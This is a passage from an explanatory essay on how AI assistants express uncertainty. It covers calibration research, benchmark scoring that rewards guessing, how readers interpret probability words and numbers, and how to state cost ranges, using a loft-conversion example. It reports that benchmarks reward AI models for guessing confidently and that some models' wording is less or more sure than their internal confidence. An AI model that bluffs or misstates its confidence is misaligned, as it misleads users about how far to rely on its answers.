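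Training a model to reason produced the opposite fault. On graduate-level science questions, a version of Llama 3.1 8B trained to reason sounded far less decisive than the original (0.46 against 0.80). It second-guessed and corrected itself more, while its internal confidence was slightly higher. Someone reading its reasoning would think the model was less sure than the internal measure implied.

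Prompts asking for faithful wording, which had worked on non-reasoning models, left average faithfulness about the same. This seems to conflict with the large improvement Tao and colleagues got by telling Claude Sonnet 4 to hedge, but they scored short answers against the truth, whereas Gani and colleagues scored reasoning steps against internal confidence.

It is harder to decide what the wording should match. Gani and colleagues used three internal measures: one based on token probabilities, one that also used the network's hidden states, and one that resampled each step ten times. These gave different results for the same text. Across whole reasoning traces, decisiveness correlated at 0.63 with the token-based measure but only 0.10 with the resampling measure. Perhaps a model has no single internal confidence for a sentence to express faithfully. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition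 is a Way Forward* (2026) argues for pursuing faithful expression anyway, because models can't fully separate what they have right from what they have wrong, and this form of honesty lets people know when to check. That aim seems reasonable, but a developer who claims to have met it should say which measure they used.

### Why models guess

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), written mostly by OpenAI researchers, gives the leading explanation of why assistants bluff. It compares a model to a student taking an exam that gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank. A guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, so leaving a blank never scores better than guessing. Nine of ten widely used AI benchmarks examined in the paper gave no credit for "I don't know". Developers choose models and training methods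 partly by these scores, so they end up selecting for guessing. On SimpleQA, OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost every question and got more than three quarters wrong, yet its accuracy was slightly higher than that of GPT-5-mini, which made far fewer errors because it often declined to answer.

Their remedy is to state the penalty in the question. The instructions name a threshold t. A correct answer earns 1 point, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. If a model's chance of being right is p, its expected score from answering is p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t), which is above zero only when p is greater than t. The penalty is 3 points for a threshold of 75% and 9 points for a threshold of 90%.

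In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) tried this on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. With penalties of 3 and 9 for a wrong answer, all four scored below zero, so each would have done better by answering "I don't know" to all 4,326 questions. When the models answered only if two independent attempts agreed, GPT-5's wrong answers fell from about 44% of the questions to 14%, but its accuracy also fell, from 49% to 42%, which would lower its score on a leaderboard that counts only right answers.

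Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025), in *Incentives or Ontology?*, reject this account. They blame the transformer, the neural network design behind most current language models. In their view, it only continues patterns of text and has no internal way to detect that it lacks a fact, so even "I don't know" is just another learned phrase. They report that an outside program stopped every false answer in their tests by checking claims against a structured set of facts and blocking the ones that failed.

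Kumaran's results count against the strong version of this. In all 24 pairings of a model with a benchmark under the standard instructions, the model withheld wrong answers more often than right ones, so training has some signal to work with. But the difference was sometimes as small as 3 percentage points, and better grading can't teach a model a fact it never learned. An outside check is a good idea where an authoritative list exists, such as a council's map of conservation areas, but there is no such list for the price of next year's loft conversion. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary of the 2025 paper, acknowledges that some questions are unanswerable but says a model can still abstain.

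Xing, an academic who replied to the paper in an article carried by ScienceAlert, makes a more practical objection. Xing argues that users want confident answers and that checking for uncertainty takes more computing than guessing, so companies have commercial reasons to have assistants guess confidently, whatever the benchmarks reward. Kalai and colleagues concede that real users rarely state a threshold. The homeowner won't mention that a wrong answer about planning costs thirty times as much as a phone call to the council, so the assistant has to work that out.

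Developers' written rules already require more than the benchmarks do. The Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for its models, ranks a right answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one. Kalai and colleagues point out that this ranking doesn't specify how much worse a wrong answer is, and a model's threshold for answering depends on that. Under the version of Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models published in January 2026, Claude should have calibrated uncertainty and avoid conveying more or less confidence than it has. This instruction covers both calibration and faithful expression, but the experiments above suggest that instructions alone don't reliably produce either.

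### Could an assistant keep an error record like the Bank's?

A developer could copy the Bank's method by sorting test questions into types, grading the answers, and adjusting the stated confidence for each type to match the share of answers that were right. Kumaran did a small version of this, adjusting the models' token probabilities on a separate set of questions before using those probabilities.

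The developer can test each new model on all the old questions in a day or so, whereas the Bank has to wait two years to find out how accurate a two-year forecast was. But a reliable record needs a lot of questions. If 80 of 100 graded answers are right, the true rate could easily be 8 points higher or lower. Collecting 100 graded answers for each of 500 types of question at each of four levels of confidence would take 200,000 answers, which is feasible for facts that a program can check but expensive for anything that needs a surveyor.

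Choosing the question types is harder than collecting the answers. Kalai and colleagues prove that, under simplified assumptions, the share of arbitrary facts, such as birthdays, that a model gets wrong after its initial training is at least about the share that appear only once in its training data. If 20% of birthdays appear once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Models rarely get a country's capital wrong, because capitals appear in the data so often. "Planning law" is therefore probably a poor category. It mixes national rules that thousands of websites repeat with one town's restrictions, which may appear in a single council document. An average over both would understate the model's accuracy on national rules and overstate it on local ones.

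Even with well-chosen categories, the assistant would need the model's own signal to tell unreliable answers from reliable ones. It would then use the record of graded answers to convert that signal into a percentage based on past results. If a question is unlike any the developer has graded, the assistant would do better to say that it has no relevant record than to give a precise figure.

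## Choosing between probability words and numbers

Suppose the assistant has a sound estimate of a 20% chance that the loft conversion needs planning permission. It can tell the homeowner that they are "unlikely" to need it or that the chance is "20%". "Unlikely" is a probability word, which states a chance without a number, and it fits easily into a sentence. But one homeowner may take it to mean 5% and another 40%.

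### How much readers disagree about a word

Wallsten, Budescu and colleagues (1986), in *Measuring the vague meanings of probability terms*, used spinners to find out what people mean by words such as "likely" and "doubtful". Each spinner showed a probability as a share of its area, and people judged how much better a word described one probability than another. From these judgements the researchers calculated a membership function for each person and word, which gives every probability a score from 0 (the word doesn't fit at all) to 1 (it fits completely). For example, someone's "likely" might score 0 at 45%, 1 at 75% and 0.4 at 98%, where that person would rather say "almost certain".

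The functions differed widely between people but were stable for each person. They also predicted fairly well which words the same person would prefer for a given probability. So people seem to use probability words consistently but mean different things by them. *Visualizing Uncertainty for Non-Expert End Users* (2021), a review of how the public reads forecasts, reports that the meaning of "likely" ranged from 50% to 99% in the 1986 work. It also cites a study in which answers for "possible" clustered around 5% and 55%. Presumably some people use the word for anything they can't rule out and others for roughly even odds.

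More than 5,000 people have taken an online quiz that Kucharski describes in *There's a realistic possibility you'll read this*, making over 150,000 judgements. They chose to take part, so they aren't a cross-section of the public. Interpretations varied most for "realistic possibility", which officially means a 40–50% chance in the UK. When Kucharski asked whether something that "could happen" or something that "might happen" was more probable, people split almost evenly.

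Country made very little difference in the quiz. For the same phrase, an American's figure was only about 1.03 times a British person's. An assistant therefore can't use a user's country to work out what probability they attach to a phrase. It might learn this over months of conversation, which no central bank could do with its readers, and Ulmer and colleagues list personalised uncertainty among their directions for research. Until somebody shows that this works, an assistant has to write for readers who interpret the same phrase differently.

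### The climate panel's fixed vocabulary

One remedy is to define the words. Reports by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research, include a table that defines "very likely" and similar phrases numerically. In *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009) tested whether readers follow these definitions. They showed 223 volunteers from a US university community 13 sentences from the panel's 2007 report, a few of them slightly altered. For each sentence, the volunteers estimated the probability the panel intended and gave its lowest and highest possible values.

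Some volunteers saw only the words, while others could also open the panel's table at any time by clicking a button. Two further groups saw a numerical range beside the word in the sentence, either the panel's own range or a narrower one. The medians below compare the volunteers whose sentences had no numbers with those whose sentences did.

| Phrase | Panel's definition | Median reading without numbers in the sentence | Median reading with numbers in the sentence |
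|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely | over 90% | 86% | 90% |
| Likely | over 66% | 67% | 70% |
| Unlikely | under 33% | 33% | 24% |
| Very unlikely | under 10% | 33% | 17% |

Without numbers, the typical volunteer did not distinguish between "unlikely" and "very unlikely". A quarter of the volunteers put "very likely" below 70%. Half of the sentences with "unlikely" or "very unlikely" also contained a "not", which probably made them harder to interpret, although Budescu and colleagues found no systematic differences between sentences that used the same phrase.

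The clickable table helped only a little. Excluding "more likely than not", only 6% of the ranges people gave fell wholly within the panel's definitions without the table, and 14% with it. Putting numbers in the sentence worked better, cutting the share of best estimates outside the definitions from 53% to 41%. An AI developer who defines "likely" on a help page should expect a similarly small benefit to the one from the panel's table.

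Readers also noticed how precise the numbers were. When the range printed beside "very likely" was only 5 points wide, the ranges readers gave averaged 11 points, compared with 23 when they saw the panel's wider range. Budescu and colleagues therefore suggested keeping the word but varying the numbers, so that one finding might be "likely (66%–85%)" and another "likely (80%–90%)".

*Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) summarises a much larger study that followed in 2014, with almost 11,000 valid responses from 25 samples in 17 languages. In every sample, people read the IPCC's statements as closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. Some of this is unavoidable, because a reader who is unsure what "very unlikely" means can guess up to 90 percentage points too high but less than 10 too low. Printing the numbers beside the words again brought readings closer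 to the IPCC's definitions. It also made readings more similar across languages, which matters for an AI assistant that answers in dozens of them.

The other remedy is to change the definitions to suit the readers. In *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis*, Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2015) calculated average membership functions from the values that over 300 American participants gave each phrase. They set the boundary between neighbouring phrases at the point where one began to fit better than the other. This gave 75–100% for "very likely", 40–75% for "likely", 15–40% for "unlikely" and 0–15% for "very unlikely". They then checked these ranges against British and Australian readings of the panel's sentences. About a quarter of the readings fell within the panel's definitions, even though these readers had its table, while 40–50% fell within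 the new ranges.

Part of that gain comes simply from "very likely" now covering 25 percentage points instead of 10. At least half of the readings still fell outside the ranges. The new range for "likely" also includes probabilities below 50%, so an assistant that called a 45% chance "likely" would mislead anyone who takes the word to mean "more likely than not".

Official bodies define probability words differently. Ho and colleagues found that the US National Intelligence Council used "very likely" for 80–95% and the UK's Defence Intelligence used it for 75–85%, and that their lists differed on every phrase. So an assistant that summarises reports from both should copy the numbers as well as the words.

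### Why the same word changes meaning

Even the same person interprets a probability word differently depending on the event it describes. Ulmer and colleagues review experiments in which people gave a probability word a higher number when the event was common. "A chance of rain" sounds more probable in Manchester than in Cairo, because readers combine what the speaker tells them with what they already believe.

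Severity has a similar effect. In one of the reviewed studies, people took "possible" to mean a higher probability when it described deafness than when it described insomnia, even when the two conditions were equally common. A likely reason is that speakers hedge bad news out of politeness, and listeners adjust their estimate upwards to compensate. An assistant that writes "it's possible that the beam is too weak" may therefore alarm a homeowner far more than it meant to, even if the homeowner would ignore the same phrase about fading paint.

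Probability words also direct attention. "Unlikely" makes people think about why an event might not happen, and "a small chance" about why it might, even when both mean about 20%. Researchers measure this by asking people to finish a sentence such as "It is unlikely that the area will be flooded, because…" and noting whether the reason is for or against a flood. In *Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science*, Juanchich, Teigen and colleagues gave 481 UK residents either "unlikely" or "there is a small possibility". People assigned the two phrases similar probabilities, averaging 24% and 19%. But 97% of those who read "unlikely" chose a reason against the event, compared with 20% of those who read "a small possibility".

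This can affect what people do. Juanchich and colleagues cite a computer game in which players were less likely to evacuate after reading that a landslide was "unlikely" than after reading that it had "a small probability". In another of their own experiments, with 802 people, a numerical chance of 10–33% directed attention towards the event, much as "a small probability" did. Saying the event was "likely" not to happen directed attention away from it, as "unlikely" did. All four versions caused about the same level of concern, however, so shifting people's attention doesn't always change how worried they are.

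"Unlikely" also sounds like disagreement. In the experiment with 481 people, 48% thought a scientist who called a temperature rise "unlikely" was disagreeing with colleagues, compared with 22% when the scientist called it "a small possibility". An earlier study that Juanchich and colleagues cite found that people more often described a 30% chance as "unlikely" if somebody had just said 50%, and as "a chance" if somebody had said 10%. An AI assistant that has learned from human conversation may well do the same. It might tell the homeowner "that's unlikely" if they write "my neighbour says I need permission", but "there's a chance you do" if they assume they don't need it. Both answers express the same estimate, but the homeowner is less likely to check after the first. It would be better for the assistant to choose between the two wordings by considering which mistake would harm the user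 more.

"Unlikely" causes a further problem when it describes quantities. Teigen (2025) describes asking people to fill in an amount that it was possible to win in a lottery, and 80% wrote $1,000. When asked for an amount that it was "almost impossible" to win, they wrote $1,000 again. Juanchich and colleagues found something similar when they showed people a graph of sea-level projections. When asked which rise was "unlikely", 60% chose a value that none of the climate models had produced, compared with 11% when the phrase was "a small possibility". People thus use "unlikely" for amounts that appear to have no chance of occurring, even though they take it to mean about 20% when they judge a probability. Psychologists call this the extremity effect.

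Adding a number to the word doesn't reliably remove this effect. Jenkins, Harris and Lark (2018), in *Understanding ‘Unlikely (20% Likelihood)’ or ‘20% Likelihood (Unlikely)’ Outcomes*, ran four experiments and found the effect with the word alone and with the word followed by a number. They advised caution about recommending that combination everywhere. *‘Unlikely’ Outcomes Might Never Occur, But What About ‘Unlikely (20% Chance)’ Outcomes?* also found the effect with the combination, but reported more accurate estimates from it than from the number alone. If an assistant tells a homeowner that the loft is "unlikely to cost £80,000" and means a one-in-five chance, the homeowner may decide that £80,000 is beyond the worst case.

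### When a word is enough

People strongly prefer to express uncertainty in words, which they find more natural. Many also avoid exact numbers because these can suggest more precision than the speaker has. Bernanke made this complaint about the fan chart's skew, and it applies to assistants too. If an assistant answers the same question with 60% on one run and 80% on the next, "probably" describes its confidence better than "68%". The climate panel had a related reason for choosing words, since they can allow for disagreement among its authors that a single number would hide.

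A less respectable reason to prefer words is that they are harder to check. Ho and colleagues note that a number may expose the speaker to more blame because it makes errors visible. Like other forecasters, developers of AI assistants therefore have a motive to be vague, which their users have no reason to share.

Those users are mostly listeners, and Ulmer and colleagues report that listeners tend to prefer numbers, while speakers tend to prefer words. In medicine and intelligence analysis, where a misunderstanding can have serious consequences, speakers tend to choose numbers too. But preferring a format is weak evidence of understanding it. *Visualizing Uncertainty for Non-Expert End Users* describes a study of climate graphics in which how well people thought they understood a graphic was largely unrelated to how well they performed.

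The same review makes a stronger case for numbers, based on how people perform with them. In its authors' own experiments, numbers conveyed likelihood better than words did. People given numerical uncertainty also made better decisions and trusted the forecast more than people given only a single value. This held for people with no more than a high-school education. In an older experiment, Zimbabwean farmers with little or no schooling in mathematics repeatedly chose crops and then spun a wheel whose sections showed the chances of a wet or a dry year, and their choices improved over the course of the experiment.

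The decision results compare stating uncertainty in numbers with not stating it, so they aren't evidence that numbers lead to better decisions than words. Ulmer and colleagues also warn that people who are less comfortable with numbers may misread them. Still, the old assumption that the public can't cope with percentages looks wrong.

Rounding addresses much of the worry about false precision. According to Ulmer and colleagues, listeners usually take round numbers as approximate and numbers such as 52 as exact. Kucharski's participants rounded without being told to, and more than half of their estimates were multiples of 10. So "about 70%" shows that the estimate is approximate, as "probably" does, without leaving readers to guess where it falls between 50% and 99%.

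How much the choice between a word and a number matters depends on the user's decision. Suppose a mistake about planning permission would be thirty times as bad as the inconvenience of calling the council. Calling is then worthwhile if the chance of needing permission is above about 3%. Readers who take "unlikely" to mean 10%, 20% or 40% should all call, so the word is as useful to them as a number.

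Now suppose the builder will open the roof for a week, and the homeowner can pay £600 for a temporary cover to avoid £2,400 of rain damage. The cover is worth buying if the chance of damage is above 25%. If the true chance is 20% and the assistant writes "unlikely", a homeowner who reads this as 33%, the median in the climate experiment, will spend £600 on a cover that isn't worth the price. A number is worth giving when common readings of the word would lead to different choices. An assistant that doesn't know what the user is deciding can't tell whether they would, so it has a good reason to give the number by default.

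### A number needs a reference

People who understand percentages can still be misled by them. In 2005 Gigerenzer and colleagues reported a survey that asked pedestrians in Amsterdam, Athens, Berlin, Milan and New York what "a 30% chance of rain tomorrow" means. To a meteorologist, it means that at least some rain falls the next day in three out of ten cases when the weather is like today's. New York was the only city where a majority gave that answer. In each of the European cities, people rated it the least appropriate of the meanings offered. They preferred the idea that it will rain for 30% of the time, followed by the idea that it will rain in 30% of the area.

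Everyone in the survey saw the same 30% figure for rain, but they disagreed about what it was a percentage of, which statisticians call the reference class. Someone whose roof will be open tomorrow would plan differently for certain rain lasting 30% of the day, or about seven hours, than for a 30% chance of any rain.

A statement such as "I'm 80% sure you don't need permission" is at least as open to misreading, and users disagree about what a figure like "85% confident" means. The 80% could mean that eight in ten answers the assistant gives with this much confidence are right, or that eight in ten lofts like this one are exempt. A hurried reader might even conclude that 80% of the building work is exempt.

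A bare "80%" doesn't distinguish between the first two meanings, which call for different remedies. If the assistant knows the rule but not the size of the loft, the homeowner can settle the doubt by measuring the loft. If it has the measurements but isn't sure that the rule is current, the homeowner should ring the council.

Budescu and colleagues also recommended defining an event before giving it a probability. People can disagree about whether a "large" change in ocean currents is "very unlikely" because they interpret either term differently. "There's a 20% chance of problems with the council" leaves the event undefined, because "problems" could mean a form to fill in or an order to take the loft down.

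### Do language models read the words as people do?

When a model picks a word for an 80% chance, it relies on patterns in its training text, and its readers may understand the word differently. Developers also use models to judge how sure an answer sounds, as Gani and colleagues did when they measured faithful expression. If the judge interprets "probably" differently from people, its scores will be inaccurate.

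Tao and colleagues compared how people and language models rate hedged sentences. They had four models write hedged answers to factual questions, at levels from high confidence to complete uncertainty. Online workers then rated 10,000 of these sentences on a scale from 0 to 100, with five ratings per sentence. GPT-5's ratings typically differed from the human average by about 14 or 17 points, depending on its instructions, and GPT-5-mini's by about 14 or 20. (These are root-mean-square differences, which give extra weight to large differences.) A small model they had trained on human ratings was off by about 7 points.

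The ratings behind that "human average" vary less than real readers' interpretations do. Workers had made obvious mistakes, such as giving a refusal to answer a score of 100. To remove these, Tao and colleagues kept only ratings near the average for each level of confidence, which left about 12,800 of 50,000. Some of the discarded ratings were careless, but others probably came from people who use the words differently. The small model therefore predicts a typical reading, and a developer can't use it to estimate how many readers would be far from that reading.

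Tao and colleagues cite work by Belem and colleagues showing that the numbers a model gives to hedges depend heavily on what it already believes. For example, a model might give "the bridge probably opened in 1932" a higher number if it already thinks the date is right. This resembles the base-rate effect in people, but the model's beliefs may be quite different from the user's.

Choosing the right word also doesn't help if a model rarely hedges. Ulmer and colleagues cite a March 2025 test by the *Columbia Journalism Review* in which ChatGPT had to identify news articles from excerpts. It was wrong 67% of the time but used phrases such as "it's possible" in only 7.5% of its responses. In their own analysis of five commercial models, the match between such wording and correctness ranged from perfect to reversed, where correct answers contained more expressions of doubt than wrong ones.

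A developer could use something like Tao and colleagues' small model to check each draft. If the assistant's confidence is 60% but the checker predicts that people will read the draft as 85% sure, the assistant can rewrite it before anyone sees it. The checker is fast enough for this. It took about a second on a set of test answers, while GPT-5 took 11 minutes on the same set.

The alternative is to train the assistant on what readers end up believing, as Band and colleagues did with a simulated reader. This helps real users only if the simulation matches how they interpret the words. Either method can bring the wording closer to how an average reader understands it, but people will still interpret the same word differently.

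### One answer written four ways

Here are four ways to tell the homeowner about the 20% chance.

| Format | Answer |
|---|---|
| Word | You're unlikely to need planning permission. |
| Number | There's about a 20% chance that you'll need planning permission. |
| Word with number | It's unlikely (about a 20% chance) that you'll need planning permission. |
| Number with its reference | There's about a 20% chance that you'll need planning permission. Of ten lofts that fit your description, I'd expect two to need it. |

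The word alone would do tolerably well on average. Readings of "unlikely" averaged 19% and 24% in two of Juanchich and colleagues' experiments, although the median was 33% in the climate experiment. Individual homeowners would vary much more than that. Nearly all of them would think of reasons why they don't need permission, so this version is probably the one most likely to make them skip the phone call. (Starting with "I think" may also change how far they rely on the answer.)

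When the assistant gives only the number, readers don't have to interpret a word, so most of the disagreement about the size of the chance should disappear. The sentence also draws attention to the possibility of needing permission, which is more expensive to overlook. It is still unclear whether the 20% refers to lofts or to the assistant's own reliability.

The third version should produce more accurate readings than the word alone, as it did for the climate panel in 17 languages, but readings will still vary. In the 2009 experiment, 41% of estimates fell outside the panel's definitions even with the numbers in the same sentence. "Unlikely" may also still incline readers somewhat towards "it won't happen". "There's a small chance, about 20%, that you'll need planning permission" would probably work better because the word and the number both suggest that it could happen, though this is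 an inference from experiments that tested them separately.

The fourth version is the longest and should cause the fewest misunderstandings, judging by the rain survey. "That fit your description" also suggests that more detail about the loft would change the answer. But the assistant can use this version only if the 20% describes lofts. If the figure comes from repeated sampling, it measures how inconsistent the model's answers are, and a sentence about ten lofts would be false. In that case, the assistant should tell the homeowner that it isn't sure of the rule and that the council can confirm it.

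## Stating a range in text

The homeowner has now measured the loft and asks again what the conversion will cost. The answer is a quantity, so the assistant needs to give a range. "Probably £40,000 to £60,000, most likely £50,000" is about as close to a fan chart as one sentence can get. It has a centre and a width, and "probably" vaguely indicates the level, which is the probability that the range contains the true cost. The assistant can mislead the homeowner by getting any of these three wrong or leaving it out.

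### One estimate at three levels

Suppose the assistant's uncertainty about the bill follows a bell curve centred on £50,000, with a standard deviation of about £7,800. It can truthfully give any of these ranges:

| Level | Range | Chance that the bill is above the range |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | £45,000 to £55,000 | 25% |
| 80% | £40,000 to £60,000 | 10% |
| 90% | £37,000 to £63,000 | 5% |

The assistant is equally unsure in all three rows. Official statistics can also express the same uncertainty with ranges of different widths. An experiment in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* used one estimate of unemployment, 1,484,000 people, with a range 71,000 people wide at 68% confidence, 142,000 at 95% and 284,000 at 99.99%.

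Suppose the assistant leaves out the level and writes only "£40,000 to £60,000". The homeowner has £65,000 in savings and wants to know whether that is enough. The chance that the bill exceeds the savings is under 1% if the range is a 90% one, about 3% if it is an 80% one, and 16% if it is a 50% one. Someone might start work at 1% but wait a year at 16%, and they can't tell from the range alone which risk they face.

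Leaving out the probability level also makes a cautious forecaster look less knowledgeable. Teigen, Løhre and Hohle (2018), in *The boundary effect*, told 250 Americans about two geologists predicting how far lava would flow. One predicted 25 to 35 km and the other 5 to 55 km, and neither gave a probability. 88% of the participants thought the geologist with the narrow range was more certain, and nearly as many thought that geologist had more advanced models. In a separate experiment, on flooding, the narrow range came with a probability of 50% and the wide one with 90%. This time 87% thought the geologist with the wide range was more certain. The scenario also differed, but the reversal is so large that the stated probabilities are probably the reason.

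### How readers fill in the range

Readers also have to imagine how the probability is spread between the two ends. In *At Home on the Range?*, Dieckmann, Peters and Gregory (2015) showed people ranges and asked whether all the values were equally likely, the middle ones were more likely, or the extremes were. According to the summary in the European Food Safety Authority's *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments*, people given no further clues split fairly evenly between "equally likely" and "the middle", and a few chose the extremes. People who were better with numbers chose the middle more often. It made little difference whether the range described an amount or a probability.

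Assuming an even spread is less accurate for a 95% range than for an 80% range. In the loft example, the chance that the bill is within £5,000 of the central estimate of £50,000 is 48%. A reader who spreads 80% evenly over £40,000 to £60,000 puts that chance at 40%, which is not far off. But the 95% range runs from £35,000 to £65,000, and a reader who spreads 95% evenly over it gets only 32%.

People seem more likely to treat all values in a range as equally likely, when they aren't, if the range is stated at a high probability level. Rinne and Mazzocco (2013), in *Inferring uncertainty from interval estimates*, gave students written forecasts of annual rainfall, such as a 95% chance that a town's total would be within 12 inches of its average. Each student saw forecasts at 60%, 75%, 90% and 95%, all implying the same bell curve, and estimated the chance of rainfall within 3, 6 and 9 inches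 of the average. Of the shapes tested, an even spread best fitted the answers of 32 of the 194 students at the 60% level, 48 at 75%, 85 at 90% and 94 at 95%. With 95% intervals, students of average mathematical ability put the chance of being within 6 inches at about 58%, when the right answer was 68%.

Even among the students with the highest scores on a maths test, an even spread was the best fit for more than half at the 90% level. Rinne and Mazzocco suspect that these students fell back on simple proportion when they had no feel for the numbers. The counts are approximate, because fitting a curve to three answers is a crude method and the students had been told to answer within 20 seconds. The trend across the four levels is clear, though, and they suggest 75% as a better convention than 90% or 95%.

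A 50% range has a different drawback, which is that the outcome falls outside it half the time. When the flood in Teigen and colleagues' experiment fell outside the 50% range but within the 90% one, participants rated the wide forecast 6.1 out of 7 for correctness and the narrow one 3.2, even though they had read that the narrow range had only an even chance of being right.

An 80% range seems a sensible default for an assistant. It is close to the level Rinne and Mazzocco favour, and if the bill is equally likely to fall above or below the range, the homeowner can remember that it has a one-in-ten chance of exceeding the upper figure. People for whom that risk is too high need a different number, such as the amount the bill has only a 2% chance of exceeding.

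### Whether to name a central value

Readers given only a range disagree about its centre. Teigen and colleagues told 195 Norwegian students that experts expected a lake to rise by 20 to 60 cm, and asked what rise one of those experts would call "most likely". Half wrote 40 cm, the midpoint, but the average answer was 34.5 cm because many of the others chose lower numbers. The format of a forecast can also shift people's guesses. In *Designing environmental uncertainty information for experts and non-experts*, Mulder, Lickiss and colleagues (2020) gave 138 people forecasts of sea-ice thickness without a central value. Participants' best guesses averaged 1.17 metres when they saw a fan, significantly higher than with the same forecasts in other formats.

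Stating the most likely value is especially useful when the range is lopsided, as it often is for building work, where unexpected costs are more common than unexpected savings. Suppose the most likely bill is £50,000 but the 80% range runs from £44,000 to £67,000. A reader who sees only the range may well plan for the midpoint, £55,500. Adding "most likely £50,000, but it could easily be a lot more" would give the reader the most likely bill and the direction of the risk, and the range would show how much more it could be.

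A central value also leaves less room for wishful thinking. *Seeing What You Want to See* (Dieckmann, Gregory and colleagues, 2017) reports two studies in which people's motivations and worldviews affected which parts of an ambiguous range they thought likely. Differences in numerical skill and reasoning ability did not explain this. The effect shrank when the researchers made the correct interpretation clear, which they did with a graph, according to the food safety guidance. Wishes could plausibly have the same effect, though this is an extrapolation from findings about worldviews. If a couple are arguing about a loft, the keen one might hear "£40,000 to £60,000" as £40,000 and the reluctant one as £60,000.

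In text, the nearest substitute for the graph is a range with a best estimate and a confidence level. In the 2015 studies, adding both to the range made people less likely to think that all values were equally probable or that the extremes were more probable than the middle.

Stating a range doesn't work on everyone. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* describes an experiment by Johnson and Slovic about a chemical in drinking water. The message gave the most likely cancer risk as 1 in a million, with a range from zero to 10 in a million. About half of the respondents thought the highest number was correct. People may be more suspicious of experts who reassure them about cancer than of an assistant that estimates the price of a loft conversion, but many homeowners would also assume that a builder's highest figure is the real one.

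The wording around the upper figure also matters. "Maximum £60,000" is false if the bill has a 10% chance of going higher. "It could reach £60,000" is safer, because people take "could" to refer to the top of the range without ruling out a higher figure. When the Norwegian students filled in how far the lake "can" rise, 79% wrote 60 cm, the top of the range, but those students still judged the statement reasonably accurate when the lake rose by 70 cm.

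### Mistaking the ends for something else

Readers often don't know that a range expresses uncertainty, though all of this assumes they do. Savelli and Joslyn discovered this by accident in experiments reported in *The Advantages of Predictive Interval Forecasts for Non‐Expert Users* (2013). They gave people forecasts of the daytime high and night-time low, each with an 80% interval, and asked them to estimate temperatures and decide whether to issue warnings, for example of a freeze. In one version, the interval appeared as a bracket, with the best forecast in the middle and a prominent key explaining each number.

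When the researchers asked for the most likely daytime high and night-time low, some people gave the upper and lower ends of the bracket. In all, 36% had read the bracket as the day's high and low. This is a deterministic construal error, which means mistaking a display of uncertainty for a statement of what will happen. People made this error because weather websites often show a high and a low, and they expected to see the same here.

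*Visualizing Uncertainty for Non-Expert End Users*, the later review by Joslyn and Savelli, describes their attempts to fix the bracket. They tried broken lines, blurred ends, a key inside the forecast, and a separate line joining the real high to the real low, but people kept making the error at about the same rate. When they replaced the graphic with a written forecast, 94% identified the high and low correctly.

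This is good news for assistants, which mostly write text, but it doesn't apply to every kind of text. One of the failed versions gave a single temperature followed by a plus/minus sign and the size of the expected error. People added or subtracted the error and thought the result was the day's high or low. Readers may misinterpret "£50,000 ± £10,000" in a similar way, so an assistant should spell out the range in a sentence.

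Builders' websites often quote price ranges that run from a basic conversion to a luxurious one. A homeowner used to these could think "£40,000 to £60,000" means that choosing cheap fittings guarantees a bill of £40,000. These experiments didn't test prices, but the weather error arose in the same way, because people were used to seeing the same format with a different meaning. This wording is much harder to misread: "For the loft you've described, with standard fittings, there's an 80% chance that the final bill will be between £40,000 and £60,000."

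The same experiments support stating a range. People who received a single temperature knew that forecasts can be wrong but not by how much, and they expected a wider spread of outcomes than those who received the 80% interval. The interval also helped people decide about warnings, because they could see whether freezing point fell inside it. The text and the bracket led to equally good decisions overall, even though more people misunderstood the bracket. In related research, most people couldn't explain such an interval accurately in their own words, so users can apparently benefit from a range without being able to define it.

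### Being right and being informative

A very wide range, like the earlier inflation forecast of 0% to 10%, is usually right but of little use, and people care a great deal about usefulness. The best-known evidence comes from *Graininess of Judgment Under Uncertainty* (1995), in which Yaniv and Foster asked people to compare two estimates of the number of United Nations members in 1987: 140 to 150, and 50 to 300. People were told the correct answer was 159, but 90% still preferred the narrower range, even though only the wider one included it.

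Yaniv and Foster explain this as a trade-off between accuracy and informativeness. They measure inaccuracy as the distance from the range's midpoint m to the truth t, divided by the range's width g:

normalised error = |t − m| / g

The narrow estimate has an error of 14/10, or 1.4, and the wide one 16/250, or about 0.06, so the wide one is much more accurate by this measure. But informativeness falls as g grows, and in this case the loss of informativeness outweighed the gain in accuracy.

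That preference is reasonable for someone who wants a rough figure. The midpoints, 145 and 175, are about equally far from 159, so the narrow range serves them no worse, and "50 to 300" gives them little information. But it is a bad preference for someone setting a budget. A homeowner who borrows £50,000 because the assistant wrote "£45,000 to £50,000" will be £8,000 short if the bill is £58,000, however close the estimate was.

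People who produce ranges make the same trade. In *Precision and Accuracy of Judgmental Estimation* (Yaniv and Foster, 1997), 43 people gave 95% intervals for 42 general-knowledge quantities, and only 43% of the intervals contained the answer. The typical participant would have needed intervals 17 times wider to reach 95%. Another group answered the same questions as if a friend had asked in conversation, and their ranges were about as wide, so asking for 95% made no clear difference. People did give wider ranges when their errors were larger, so the ranges worked better as a guide to the size of the likely error than as limits.

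Sometimes a range wide enough to be safe is too wide to be useful. Ackerman and Goldsmith (2008) found that people who knew little about a question often gave an answer too precise for their own level of confidence, even though they could make it as coarse as they liked. When "don't know" was an option, people could use it to avoid choosing between an answer they weren't confident in and one too coarse to be useful. If the assistant's 80% range for the loft is £15,000 to £150,000, it should likewise say that it can't give a useful estimate until it knows more about the loft.

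### Would user ratings favour narrow ranges?

Developers train assistants partly to give answers that people rate highly. If raters prefer narrow ranges, this training could teach an assistant to give ranges that are too narrow.

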